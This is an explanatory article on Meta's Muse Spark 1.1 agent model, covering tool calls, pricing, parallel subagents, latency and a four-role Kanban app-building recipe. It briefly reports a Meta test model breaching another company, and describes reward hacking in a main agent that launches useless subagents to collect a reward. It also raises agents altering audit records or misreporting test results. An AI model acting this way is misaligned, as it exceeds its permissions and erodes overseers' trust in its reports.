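# Parallel agents, long sessions and computer use in Meta's Muse Spark 1.1

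## Muse Spark 1.1 and how an AI agent works

Muse Spark 1.1 is an AI model that Meta released on 9 July 2026. It takes in text, images and video and produces text. Meta Superintelligence Labs, the research group under Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, built it mainly for agentic work, meaning jobs that take many steps and involve other software, such as repairing a program or placing an order on a website. Meta has released stronger models since, so the scores for Muse Spark 1.1 reflect what Meta's models could do in mid-2026.

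### The agent loop

A language model on its own can only turn input into text, so it cannot open a file or press a button. An agent is a model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until the task ends. *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API* (de Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026), which is written for outside developers, breaks the loop into reading, reasoning, acting and observing, and uses a failing test as one of its examples.

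In programming, a test is a short program that checks another one. Suppose a website has a function that cuts a long list into pages of ten, and a test that passes only if page two starts with item 11, but the function starts it with item 12. The agent first reads both files. It then reasons that the function adds one too many when calculating where a page begins. It acts by changing that line and running the test again. Finally, it observes the test's output. If the test passes, the agent can stop. If there is a new error message, the agent uses it in another round. On a sample project with five planted bugs, Muse Spark fixed all five in an average of 7.6 turns.

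To take one of these actions, the model outputs a tool call, a structured request that names a function (such as reading a file or running a command) and fills in the details. The program around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result. The harness also supplies the tools and determines what the model sees. Developers can connect Muse Spark 1.1 to harnesses such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenCode, a coding program that runs in a terminal window.

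A harness can be as short as a few dozen lines of code. De Paola and colleagues give an example that answers what to pack for three days in Reykjavik. The code offers the model two tools. One is a web search, which runs on Meta's servers. The other is a function in the developer's own program that takes a description of the weather and a number of days and returns a packing list. The model can look up the forecast and then request the packing function with, for instance, "cold, rain" and 3 as its inputs. The code runs the function (rain adds a jacket, cold adds warm layers), sends back the list with the identifier of the request, and calls the model again. When a response contains no request for that function, the code prints the response and stops. An agent this simple ends the task when the model stops requesting tools, whether or not the work is right. A better stopping point is when the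 work passes a test like the one for the page function.

Developers can write tools themselves or use ready-made ones from an MCP server, which offers tools such as access to a calendar or a company database through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. The harness is also the natural place to set limits. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) advises developers to give the model a strict list of allowed tools and an isolated workspace.

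Every round makes the session longer, which eventually becomes a problem. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so each call has to include the instructions, files, test output and earlier steps that the model still needs. Meta's servers can store this session history for the developer, but the model still has to process it. Models process text and images as tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and the context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. For Muse Spark 1.1, the limit is 1,048,576 input tokens, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The first Muse Spark had about a quarter of that, 262,000 tokens, according to *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis' write-up of its own measurements.

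Muse Spark 1.1 also generates reasoning tokens before it answers or acts. Developers control how much it reasons with the reasoning effort setting, which runs from minimal to xhigh (extra high). Meta bills reasoning tokens as output, so an agent costs more to run when it reasons more.

When a task is too broad for one loop, a main agent can plan the whole task and give parts of it to subagents, each of which runs its own loop and reports back. *Meta launches flagship Muse Spark 1.1 model with multi-agent upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) describes this as the usual arrangement when several agents automate a job together.

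### The release of 9 July 2026

When Meta announced the original model on 8 April in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), only select users had access to its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The July announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), came with a public preview of the new Meta Model API. According to Reuters' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.1 with preview open to developers* (2026), this was Meta's first paid access to its models and put the company in direct competition with Anthropic and OpenAI. The preview was open only to developers in the United States. De Paola and colleagues call it self-serve, while *Meta Sparks A Price War* mentions a waitlist and $20 of starting credit. The model was also available for free as the "Thinking" mode of the Meta AI app and the meta.ai website.

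Meta charged $1.25 per million tokens of input and $4.25 per million tokens of output. Input repeated from an earlier call cost $0.15 per million tokens if Meta's servers still held it in a cache. This discount matters a great deal for agents, because they send the same material over and over. If a session has 50 calls, each with the same 200,000 tokens of files and earlier steps, the input costs $12.50 at the full rate, but about $1.70 if every call after the first draws on the cache.

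A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use if it needs many tokens to complete a task. Artificial Analysis, which had helped Meta evaluate Muse Spark 1.1 before release, estimated that the model cost an average of $0.26 per task on the company's Intelligence Index, a composite of nine evaluations. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched Muse Spark's score of 51 but cost more, at $0.89 and $0.37 per task. OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna cost less, at $0.21.

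Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, talked mostly about price that day. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) quotes his post on X, which described the aim as "strong agentic and multimodal models at very low cost". In a Bloomberg interview, he called some other labs' pricing "very extreme", with "very high margins", according to a passage reproduced by the technology writer M.G. Siegler. In the same passage, Bloomberg put Meta's prices at roughly a quarter of those for top models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The gap was wider for output tokens, for which Anthropic charged $25 per million for Claude Opus 4.8 and $50 for Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Martin Peers, of The Information, read the prices as a sign that Meta meant to spend a fortune on subsidies to win customers from its rivals.

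In an interview for Axios' *Meta updates its Spark model, releases developer version* (2026), Wang said that coding and agentic tasks "were priority areas for us." He described a future Meta AI that could plan a party or a vacation and take more direct action on its own. He also thought that no rival could copy the advantage Meta had in its billions of users and how much it knows about them.

In its evaluation report, Meta compared Muse Spark 1.1 with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 models to the public the same day, and Anthropic already had Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Weiss pointed out that Meta did not say how its model compared with OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest. In a comparison by Artificial Analysis a day later, Claude Fable 5 scored 60 points, GPT-5.6 Sol 59, Claude Opus 4.8 56 and Muse Spark 1.1 51. Muse Spark 1.1's score is a second-tier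 result at a low price, and an eight-point gain on the first Muse Spark in three months.

Muse Spark 1.1 was Meta's newest Muse Spark for less than four weeks. On 5 August Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 and its own coding harness, Muse Code. Willison's *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) quotes a description of the model as "a coding-focused update". Muse Glimmer, a small open model that people can run on their own machines, followed on 10 August, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Muse Spark 1.3 came out on 2 September. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) stresses longer work and more questions to the user, while Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* mentions that a Meta model in testing had breached another company. Meta released the larger Muse Wonder models on 12 October, which *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents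 as the company's most capable, and Muse Spark Open, whose weights anyone can download, on 15 October. Muse Ember, released on 9 November, is the newest model as of early December. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) gives its price as $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, and recommends it for the routine steps that agents repeat all day.

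### What Meta claimed

In April, Meta named "long-horizon agentic systems and coding workflows" as performance gaps in the first Muse Spark. Long-horizon work requires an agent to keep going through a long chain of steps. The same post introduced Contemplating mode, in which several agents reason about a hard question in parallel. The July announcement reads largely as a response to the gaps Meta had named. Outside measurements point to progress on both. Artificial Analysis recorded a rise from 59 to 71 on its Coding Index, and from 1144 to 1376 on GDPval-AA v2, a rating of agentic office work on which Muse Spark 1.1 still trailed the leading models. Neither figure separately measures the four abilities Meta promoted in the new model.

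According to Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 can act as a main agent that gathers context, makes a plan and passes the work to subagents running in parallel. Meta says that as a subagent, the model keeps to its own job, understands the tools it has and recognises when to escalate, or hand a decision back to the main agent. Meta also says it trained the model to organise these teams so as to shorten end-to-end latency, the time from the request to the finished result. This claim about speed doesn't address whether a team gives better answers than one agent, or what it costs to run, given that every subagent uses its own tokens.

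Meta says that the model "can actively manage its context window of 1 million tokens". By Meta's account, it remembers its actions, finds information from much earlier work, and compacts the session, which means replacing earlier parts with a shorter record that keeps the critical steps so that the work can continue. Meta does not spell out how this work is divided between the model and the harness, the software around it. *Meta Sparks A Price War* takes Meta to mean that the model itself manages the context. But de Paola and colleagues, on Meta's own developer site, tell developers that the management of the working context is "still on you", and Meta elsewhere lists context compaction among the common features of coding harnesses that the model supports. Probably both play a part, since a model can be good at writing the shorter record while the harness determines when to request one.

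Third, Muse Spark 1.1 is capable of computer use, which means operating software as a person would, through screenshots, mouse actions and keystrokes, where a coding agent would send commands. Meta says that the model excels at tasks that run across several applications while the information in them changes, that it keeps track through extended sessions, and that it navigates unfamiliar interfaces with "minimal human intervention". Meta gives no figure for that phrase, though an agent that needs help once an hour is much more useful than one that needs it every five minutes.

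Meta's last claim is that the model can tell which jobs call for a script, a few lines of code that automate a task, and which are better done by hand on the screen. A script is faster for renaming 300 files, but clicking is simpler for renaming one. Meta says it trained the model to write scripts where automation is faster, to click where that is simpler, and to send actions in batches instead of one at a time. Only Meta can report what it trained the model to do, but outsiders can check whether the model now does it and how often it picks the wrong method.

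### What Meta did not disclose

They have to check from the outside, because Meta has published very little about how it made the model. According to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, Meta has not disclosed the parameter count (the number of adjustable values, the usual measure of a model's size), the architecture, the training data or the training methods. In the evaluation report, Meta describes Muse Spark 1.1 as building upon Muse Spark 1.0, which could mean further training of the same network or something more extensive. In October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gave Muse Spark Open's parameter count as 816 billion, of which 42 billion are active at a time, but Meta does not say there that version 1.1 had the same size.

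The closest thing to a published method is Meta's April description of how it trained the first Muse Spark. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a score for each attempt adjusts its later behaviour. The score rewarded correct answers and penalised long thinking. On some tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to compress its reasoning into far fewer tokens, and later lengthened it again and improved further. Meta also reported that several agents thinking in parallel could beat one agent thinking for longer, with a comparable waiting time. Meta may have trained Muse Spark 1.1 to delegate in a similar way, with a score for the correct result and a penalty for the total time. Its remark about latency fits that guess, but Meta has not confirmed it. Nor has it said which tasks Muse Spark 1.1 practised on, or how it scored a decision to escalate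 or to write a script.

The gap makes it hard to tell what caused a success. In *Meta Sparks A Price War*, DeepLearning.AI argues that abilities keep moving from the code around models into the models themselves, and that delegation, escalation and context management are the latest to move. That may well be right, but in Meta's own demonstrations, Meta chooses both the model and the harness, and a viewer sees only their combined result. The API lets developers run a better experiment by changing only the harness or only the model. Where nobody has done that, any explanation of why Muse Spark 1.1 split up a job or used a script is an inference from its behaviour and Meta's published example code.

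## Dividing a web search among parallel agents

Meta tested how well Muse Spark 1.1 runs a team of agents on WideSearch, a benchmark of web searches whose answers fill a table. These searches are easy to divide because one agent can fill the top half of a table while another fills the bottom half.

### What WideSearch measures

*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, presents 200 tasks based on real users' questions, half in English and half in Chinese. In one, a student who wants to start a master's degree in civil engineering in 2026 asks for the minimum grade average at the eight Ivy League universities and Australia's Group of Eight. The agent receives the question and the column headings, works out which universities belong in the table, and looks up a value for every cell. Each step is easy, but there are many of them. Another task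 asks for the date, tour name, country, city and venue of every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, which takes 533 rows. People who did a sample of the tasks by hand needed, on average, 2.33 hours and 44 web pages per task.

The strictest score is the success rate, the share of tasks in which the whole table is right. A single wrong venue among the 533 concerts makes the task a failure. Wong and colleagues also give partial credit with item-level F1, which combines precision, the share of the agent's cells that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct table that the agent found. If the correct table has 100 cells and an agent fills in 80, getting 72 right, its precision is 90%, its recall is 72%, and its F1 (twice their product divided by their sum) is 80%. A program checks cells that have to match exactly, such as dates, and a language model judges cells that can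 have several wordings, such as venue names. The automatic grades agreed with human experts' grades about 98% of the time.

In August 2025, the best system got 5.1% of the tables completely right. The later conference version of *WideSearch* reports a best score of 7%. People working alone, with any tools and as much time as they wanted, got 20%.

Wong and colleagues tested seven models, each both alone and as a main agent with subagents that searched in parallel. All seven had a higher item-level F1 as a team, with gains of 3.0 to 6.8 points. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, rose from 57.9% to 62.2%. Its success rate only rose from 2.3% to 3.6%, and one other model's success rate fell slightly. The teams also searched more. Claude Sonnet 4 went from about 8 searches per task to 28, so some of its gain may simply come from looking at more pages.

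The most common weakness was poor recall. Models often broke a question into an incomplete set of smaller ones and so never searched for part of the answer. The result therefore depends heavily on the main agent's plan. If the plan leaves out one of the Australian universities, probably no subagent will look it up.

### One model in every role

In Meta's test, Muse Spark 1.1 was both the main agent and every subagent, two jobs that call for rather different skills.

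To answer the student's question, the main agent might first confirm which universities belong to the Group of Eight, then give each subagent four universities to look up. It also needs to write good instructions, because a subagent may have little information about the task beyond what the main agent passes on. If one subagent reports grades on a four-point scale and another reports percentages, the main agent has to reconcile them later. Here the model decides how to divide the work, whereas some developers fix each agent's role in advance.

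A subagent should escalate when a decision would go beyond its permissions, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. In a search, a subagent might discover that one university no longer offers the degree. It can't tell whether the student wants an empty row or no row at all, and if it guesses, the main agent may never learn that there was a choice to make. WideSearch grades only the finished table, so it can't show how often a subagent escalated when it should have. (Tests of when the model turns to its user are a separate matter.)

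Meta ran the main agent at several levels of reasoning effort and let it choose each subagent's effort, up to its own level. A main agent on a high setting could assign low effort to a subagent copying out a list of tour dates and high effort to one reasoning about conflicting sources. On a low setting, every agent has to work at low effort. This arrangement is sensible, but it makes the results harder to interpret. If the score rises with the main agent's effort, the main agent may have planned better or the subagents may have searched more carefully.

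For the score itself, a language model extracts the table from the answer and matches it against the correct one. Meta then reports F-beta, a general form of F1:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

When β is 1, this is the ordinary F1 score. A higher β gives more weight to recall, and a lower one to precision. The agent above, with 90% precision and 72% recall, would score 80% with a β of 1, 75% with 2, and 86% with 0.5. Meta doesn't say what β it used or whether it counted cells or whole rows, so its scores may not be comparable with those of Wong and colleagues.

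Meta shows its WideSearch scores and latencies only in a chart. In its launch post, it says the model tackles complex projects "significantly faster" than the first Muse Spark, but gives no number. Meta does describe how it measured speed.

### The critical path

Meta estimates how long a user would wait by counting tokens. A model generates its output one token after another, so a longer output takes longer. When several subagents run side by side, however, the main agent has to wait only for the slowest of them. Meta therefore counts the longest subagent trace (everything that one subagent generates) in each group that runs in parallel, and leaves out the others:

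latency ≈ main agent's tokens + longest trace in group 1 + longest trace in group 2 + …

The result is the length of the critical path, the longest chain of steps that have to happen one after another.

In a hypothetical search, a main agent uses 4,000 tokens on planning, then hands the work to five subagents, which use 6,000, 8,000, 5,000, 20,000 and 7,000 tokens. The main agent then uses 3,000 tokens to combine their findings. The agents generate 53,000 tokens in total, but the critical path is 4,000 + 20,000 + 3,000 = 27,000. *Meta Sparks A Price War* gives the model's speed as 119 tokens per second. At that rate, generating the critical path takes just under four minutes, while generating all 53,000 tokens in sequence would take more than seven.

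The fourth subagent causes most of the wait. If the main agent splits that job evenly between two subagents, each uses 10,000 tokens, and the critical path falls to 4,000 + 10,000 + 3,000 = 17,000 tokens, or less than two and a half minutes. The total is still 53,000 tokens, and at Meta's launch price the output still costs about 23 cents. Splitting one of the other jobs instead would save no time. Adding more subagents can't shorten the path below 7,000 tokens, because the main agent's own output stays on it.

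A split usually adds work. Both new subagents have to read their instructions, they may open some of the same pages, and the main agent has an extra report to read.

Meta calls its measure an approximation. It doesn't count the time that search engines and websites take to respond, so a subagent with a short trace could still finish last because of a slow site. It also doesn't count time spent queueing. If a developer's account allows only three of the five subagents to run at once, the other two have to wait, but the formula treats all five as running at the same time.

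The critical-path measure also leaves out input tokens, which take time to process and can cost far more than output. If each of the five subagents makes 20 calls to the model, with an average of 30,000 tokens of instructions and web pages per call, the input totals 3 million tokens. That would cost $3.75 at the full launch price, or $0.45 if all of it came from the cache, which is unlikely. Either way, the input costs more than the output, which costs 23 cents.

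### Several agents on the same problem

In the first Muse Spark's Contemplating mode, by contrast, all the agents work on the same problem. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* describes a multi-round process in which the system generates solutions, refines them repeatedly and combines them into one final answer.

In such a system, each agent attempts the whole of a hard physics problem. This helps when a single attempt is unreliable, since one agent may find an approach that the others missed, but it doesn't make the job any shorter. In WideSearch the subagents fill different rows, and the main benefits are coverage and speed. A team could combine the two methods by giving the same rows to two subagents and comparing their answers, which would roughly double the work.

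Meta reported that Contemplating mode scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, and 38% on FrontierScience Research, a test of scientific research problems. These results are from April, and newer models have since beaten the Humanity's Last Exam score. *Life After Llama*, an earlier article from DeepLearning.AI, compares the 58% with the 39.9% that Artificial Analysis measured for Muse Spark in its ordinary Thinking mode. Different testers produced the two scores, so the extra agents may not account for the whole 18-point gap.

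Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) provides a closer comparison, with results from the same tests for Muse Spark with and without the mode. With it, the score rose from 87.3% to 93.7% on ProtocolQA, which covers laboratory procedures, and from 55.7% to 60.9% on a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, but fell from 54.4% to 52.0% on a molecular biology test. These effects are much smaller than 18 points, although other subjects might benefit more. Meta also says in the report that the mode needs "substantially more inference-time compute", meaning more computation for each answer.

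### How another company trained a main agent

Meta hasn't explained how it taught Muse Spark 1.1 to delegate, but the Chinese company Moonshot AI has done so for its own model, Kimi K2.5. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of the field, calls it the most openly documented industrial case in its collection. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), explains how the company trained the system, which it calls Agent Swarm.

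Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train only the main agent. The subagents were copies of earlier versions of the model and did not change during this training. Moonshot froze them because it is hard to tell from a team's final score which agent deserves the credit. If a table comes out wrong, the plan may have been bad, or a subagent may have misread a page. With the subagents frozen, Moonshot could treat their reports like search results, as information the main agent has to use well. It began with small subagents to save computing power and later switched to larger ones.

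For each attempt at a task, the main agent received a reward with three parts:

reward = λ₁ × reward for starting subagents + λ₂ × share of subtasks finished + quality of the final result

Moonshot added the first two parts to prevent specific failures. A main agent that isn't yet good at delegating gets better results by doing everything itself, so it may never learn to delegate. Moonshot calls this serial collapse and counteracts it with the first part, a reward for starting subagents. But the main agent can collect that reward by starting lots of subagents with nothing useful to do. The second part makes this less attractive by rewarding subtasks that subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero over training, so that by the end only the last part, the quality of the result, counts.

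Moonshot also limited the number of critical steps in each attempt. For every stage of a task, it added the main agent's steps to those of the busiest subagent. If the main agent takes one step and three subagents take 10, 12 and 40, the stage counts as 41 critical steps. Dividing the longest job evenly between two subagents reduces the count to 21, while adding a subagent to either of the shorter jobs leaves it at 41. Meta's calculation is nearly the same but counts tokens instead of steps. It is probably closer to the real waiting time, since one step can involve a few words of reasoning or several pages.

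The training tasks involved searching many independent sources, reading long documents or downloading large numbers of files. A single agent would have struggled to finish them within the step limit, but the tasks included no instruction to work in parallel. As training went on, the main agent ran more subagents at once and its accuracy rose.

On WideSearch, Kimi K2.5 scored an item-level F1 of 72.8% as a single agent and 79.0% with Agent Swarm. According to Kimi's launch post, the swarm also needed 3 to 4.5 times fewer critical steps to reach a given score, with the largest reductions at the highest scores. The post's notes say that Moonshot counted a task as failed when the single agent's work outgrew its context window of 256,000 tokens. This may partly explain the swarm's higher score, because each subagent has its own context window, which gives the swarm much more room for web pages.

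Results on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, suggest that room in the context window can matter a great deal. The model card for *Kimi K2.5* reports 60.6% for a single agent, 74.9% when the harness managed that agent's context, and 78.4% for Agent Swarm. Context management alone accounted for most of the improvement. Muse Spark 1.1 has a window of about a million tokens, so it may gain less than Kimi K2.5 did from the extra room that subagents provide.

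Agent Swarm could use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps, and Moonshot raised the limits to 300 and 4,000 for the next version, Kimi K2.6. But a larger team isn't necessarily faster. *SwarmBench* (2026) tests models as main agents and measures both their parallelism rate and their parallelism gain. The rate is the average number of subagents running at once. The gain is the time the work would take in sequence divided by the time it actually took. Kimi K2.5 had the highest rate of the models tested, but its gain was no better than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer subagents at once. In the earlier example, if tokens stand in for time, the gain is about 2.0 with five subagents and 3.1 after the split. The sixth subagent helps so much only because it takes on half of the longest job.

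### When several agents beat one

A fair comparison between a team and a single agent requires giving both the same resources. The WideSearch experiments of 2025 did not do this, but Kim, Gu and colleagues tried to in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, with identical tools and instructions. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team, in which the agents worked independently, reported to a main agent, discussed the task as equals, or combined the last two arrangements. A whole team had the same maximum number of rounds as a single agent, so each member had fewer.

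The results varied enormously with the task. The percentages below are changes relative to the average score of a single agent.

| Benchmark | Task | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Work of a junior financial analyst | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | −35% to +9% |
| WorkBench | Common office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | −15% to −2% |
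| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | −19% with a main agent, +2% with independent agents |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

Financial analysis suits a team because the agents can go through news and company filings at the same time. With a main agent in charge, the average score rose from 0.349 to 0.631. In PlanCraft, by contrast, the steps depend on each other. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall in three turns. In a team, one agent looked up the recipe, a second checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. The first two jobs didn't need separate agents, because the recipe took only a moment to look up and every agent could already see the inventory.

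The web result is the most relevant one for Meta's test. Teams with a main agent, the arrangement that Meta uses, did only 0.2% better than single agents on BrowseComp-Plus. Questions in that benchmark require finding particular information, which may take a chain of clues. The gain may be larger on WideSearch, which is closer to the financial tasks because its tables have many cells that agents can look up separately.

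Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time, presumably because there was less to gain and coordination still used up resources. Their statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in the results, though it picked the best arrangement in 87% of new cases. On two of the benchmarks, they tested each configuration on only 20 tasks. The models they tested were older than Muse Spark 1.1 and may not have been trained to lead a team. A model with that training might have given the stone wall task to a single agent.

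*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) looks at questions in which each step needs the result of the previous one, such as finding the director of a film and then the director's birthplace. With equal budgets of thinking tokens, single agents did as well as teams or better across three model families. According to the paper, this is because agents in a team have to communicate through messages, which can lose information but can't add any that the sender didn't have. A single agent keeps all its earlier reasoning in view. The limits of messages matter less for a table of universities, where a subagent may only need to pass on a number and a link to its source.

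*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how token use changed with team size when agents built web applications together. Tokens per agent fell until teams reached about eight agents, then rose as coordination took up more of the work. Eight isn't necessarily the ideal number, because total token use kept growing with team size, and a web search needs less coordination than an application whose parts have to fit together.

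A team of agents can finish sooner than a single agent even if it does no better for the same amount of work, and that speed may be worth paying for when someone needs 533 concert dates before a meeting. To find out whether Muse Spark 1.1 also gives better answers as a team, Meta would need to test it on WideSearch with and without subagents, using the same total number of tokens each time. Meta doesn't mention such a comparison in its published method.

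## A four-role software team built from one model

In Meta's web search test, Muse Spark 1.1 chose how to divide the work, but in one of Meta's recipes for developers, a person sets up the team in advance. De Paola and colleagues describe four agents, all running Muse Spark, that turn a one-line idea into a working app and its launch materials. The agents act as a product manager, a backend engineer (who builds the part that stores and processes data), a frontend engineer (who builds what users see) and a technical writer.

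The agents share a Kanban board, a set of task cards that move through stages such as "ready", "running" and "done". The commands in Meta's sample code begin with "hermes", so the recipe appears to run on Hermes Agent, a harness from the AI company Nous Research. Nous Research's *Kanban*, the documentation for the harness's board, covers many of the mechanics that Meta leaves out.

### One task from idea to delivery

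Suppose the idea is "an app for flatmates to share bills". The product manager can interview the user, so it might ask whether the flatmates always split bills equally. It then creates three cards: one for the backend engineer to calculate who owes what, one for the frontend engineer to build a page that shows the balances, and one for the writer to draft the launch announcement. The page needs the calculation, so the product manager makes the calculation card a parent of the page card. It makes both of those cards parents of the announcement card.

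The page card starts in the "todo" stage. A program called the dispatcher checks the board every 60 seconds by default. Once the backend engineer marks the calculation as done, the dispatcher moves the page card to "ready" and starts the frontend engineer. The frontend engineer first requests its card, which comes with the instructions, any comments and a summary of the finished calculation.

In this example, according to the summary, the calculation rounds every share down to a whole cent. If three people share a $10 pizza, their shares come to $9.99, and the backend engineer has left the missing cent for the page's code to handle. The frontend engineer disagrees, because every other page would need the same fix. It explains this in a comment, marks its card as blocked and stops.

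The board can notify the product manager, which decides in another comment that whoever paid for the pizza absorbs the extra cent and that the calculation should handle this. The product manager then creates a backend card for the change, makes it a parent of the page card, and unblocks the page card, which returns to "todo". When the backend change is done, the dispatcher starts the frontend engineer again, which reads the whole thread, including the decision, and builds the page. The engineer then marks the page card as done, with a summary of the files it changed and the tests it ran. The writer's card now has no unfinished parents, so the dispatcher starts the writer.

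### The failures behind the rules

According to Meta, the product manager has no terminal, so it can't build the app itself. Without such a limit, a main agent may do all the work alone, a failure that Moonshot had to counteract when it trained Kimi K2.5. Limiting the tools that the harness offers an agent is more reliable than telling the agent to stay in its role, because a model can ignore an instruction.

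The specialists negotiate only through comments on the board, which protects their work from crashes and lost context. Hermes also lets a main agent call a subagent directly and wait for its answer, but Nous Research warns that a failed subagent can't resume, and that the record of its work disappears when Hermes compresses the main agent's context. The board stores every handoff in a database, and a new process can take over a card after a crash. However, this approach depends heavily on how well the agents write. If the frontend engineer had blocked its card with only the comment "rounding problem", the product manager would have had little information on which to base a ruling.

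Because the cards are linked, the agents don't have to check on each other. Without the links, the frontend engineer might start too early and guess the format of the balances, or repeatedly ask whether the calculation is ready. Each check would require another call to the model. The dispatcher also checks repeatedly, but it is ordinary code and uses no tokens. At the default setting, it can delay each handoff by up to a minute.

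A wrong link between cards can stop the work. Nous Research gives the example of a blocked agent that creates a card for the piece it is missing, then makes it a child of the blocked card. The two cards then wait for each other, so neither runs.

Having one arbiter keeps the two engineers from endlessly reversing each other's decisions. It also means that if the product manager misunderstands the user's idea, the mistake reaches every card. An arbiter without a terminal can't run the app, so it has to base its rulings on the engineers' reports.

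Meta calls the run "replayable and auditable" because every decision is recorded as a comment on a task. A person could look up when the team decided who absorbs the extra cent, and why. The same idea might still produce a different app a second time, since a model's output varies. The comments record only what the agents wrote, so if an engineer claims that the tests passed, an auditor still has to check. Nous Research notes that Hermes's safeguards for completing cards don't prevent direct changes to the database, so an agent with a shell (a tool for running commands) could in principle alter the record.

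### The product manager's file access

De Paola and colleagues write that the product manager gets "no file or shell access". But the sample configuration gives it the "file" tools, along with "kanban", "clarify", "memory" and "todo". The backend engineer gets the same sets of tools, except that it has "shell" instead of "clarify", which lets the product manager question the user.

The "file" tools presumably allow writing as well as reading, since Meta gives them to the engineer to build with. If so, the product manager can change code but can't run it, which is risky. After ruling on the extra cent, it could edit the calculation without testing the change, and perhaps without a comment, while the backend engineer was working on the same file. The rule that the manager only coordinates would then depend on the model's compliance.

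The configuration may be right and the description wrong. For example, a product manager might need to read a specification the user supplies. Read-only access would be enough for that.

Meta's tool restrictions may also fail to take effect. Its commands use a general "toolsets" setting, which Nous Research now describes as a legacy option. Hermes uses that setting only if the profile has no saved list of tools for the current platform, such as the terminal or Telegram. Meta creates the product manager by cloning a base profile. If the clone inherits a saved list, that list may override Meta's restrictions and could even give the product manager a shell.

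The mismatch was still in Meta's post in late August, and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* page still listed the four-role recipe in September. Developers who copy the sample should remove "file" from the product manager's list, then test the restriction by asking the product manager to create a file and run a command, both of which should fail.

### Testing the design against known failures

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 records of agent teams at work in seven systems and sorted the failures into 14 types. These fall into three groups: flaws in the system's design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of the work.

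Meta's design addresses several of these failures. Restricted tools make it harder for an agent to abandon its role, and the comment threads help prevent the loss of earlier conversation. Another failure is not asking for clarification. The product manager has a tool for asking the user questions, but nothing in the design makes it ask when it should.

Checking is the weakest part. Cemri and colleagues describe an agent that checks that a chess program compiles, but not that it follows the rules of chess. Meta's team has no tester, and its product manager isn't supposed to be able to run anything, so the engineers check their own work. Hermes could help, because it lets an agent send a card to a "review" stage, where a reviewer approves the work or sends it back. For changes to a shared code repository on GitHub, Hermes can also refuse to complete a card until the required tests pass. Meta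 mentions neither feature in its description. Adding tests would be more useful than adding another agent, because a reviewer that runs the same model may well share the engineer's blind spots.

Dividing the work at all may also be a mistake. Kim and colleagues found that teams did much worse than single agents in the Minecraft crafting test, where each step depended on the one before. The three cards for the bill-sharing app form a similar chain, so the agents never work at the same time. A single agent could have written the calculation and the page in one session, and settled the extra cent without a comment, a ruling or a restart. The team could gain speed only if the product manager set the format of the balances first, so that both engineers could work in parallel.

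The recipe demonstrates that four agents can produce an app and its launch copy, but Meta gives no figures for its success rate, cost or running time. The recipe also doesn't show how much help the agents need from the user, or whether the app is better than one that a single agent would build.

### Fixed roles or free delegation

In the recipe, a person chooses the roles, the tools and the arbiter, but the product manager agent decides what goes on the cards. In the web search test, the main agent also decided each subagent's role. That freedom suits a search because the best way to divide the work depends on the question. Compiling a table of 533 concerts, for example, doesn't require a technical writer. Fixed roles make more sense when every project involves the same kinds of work, or when a company wants to control what each agent can access.

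The length of the job matters too. Nous Research recommends direct delegation when the main agent needs a short answer before it can continue, and the board when work has to survive restarts or may need a person's input. For Claude Code, Anthropic similarly recommends subagents for quick, focused jobs, and teams when agents need to share findings and challenge each other. Teams use more tokens because every member is a separate instance of Claude.

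Atlassian, which sells the task board Jira, argues that fixed code should do the scheduling, since the job needs "only to be right every time". That seems right for the mechanical step of releasing a card once its parent cards are done. But writing the cards takes intelligence, and a dispatcher doesn't check whether a card is useful before releasing it.

Nous Research also suggests using a powerful model for planning and cheaper models for the other roles, which use most of the tokens. Meta uses Muse Spark for every role, which is simpler to set up.

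### Muse Code

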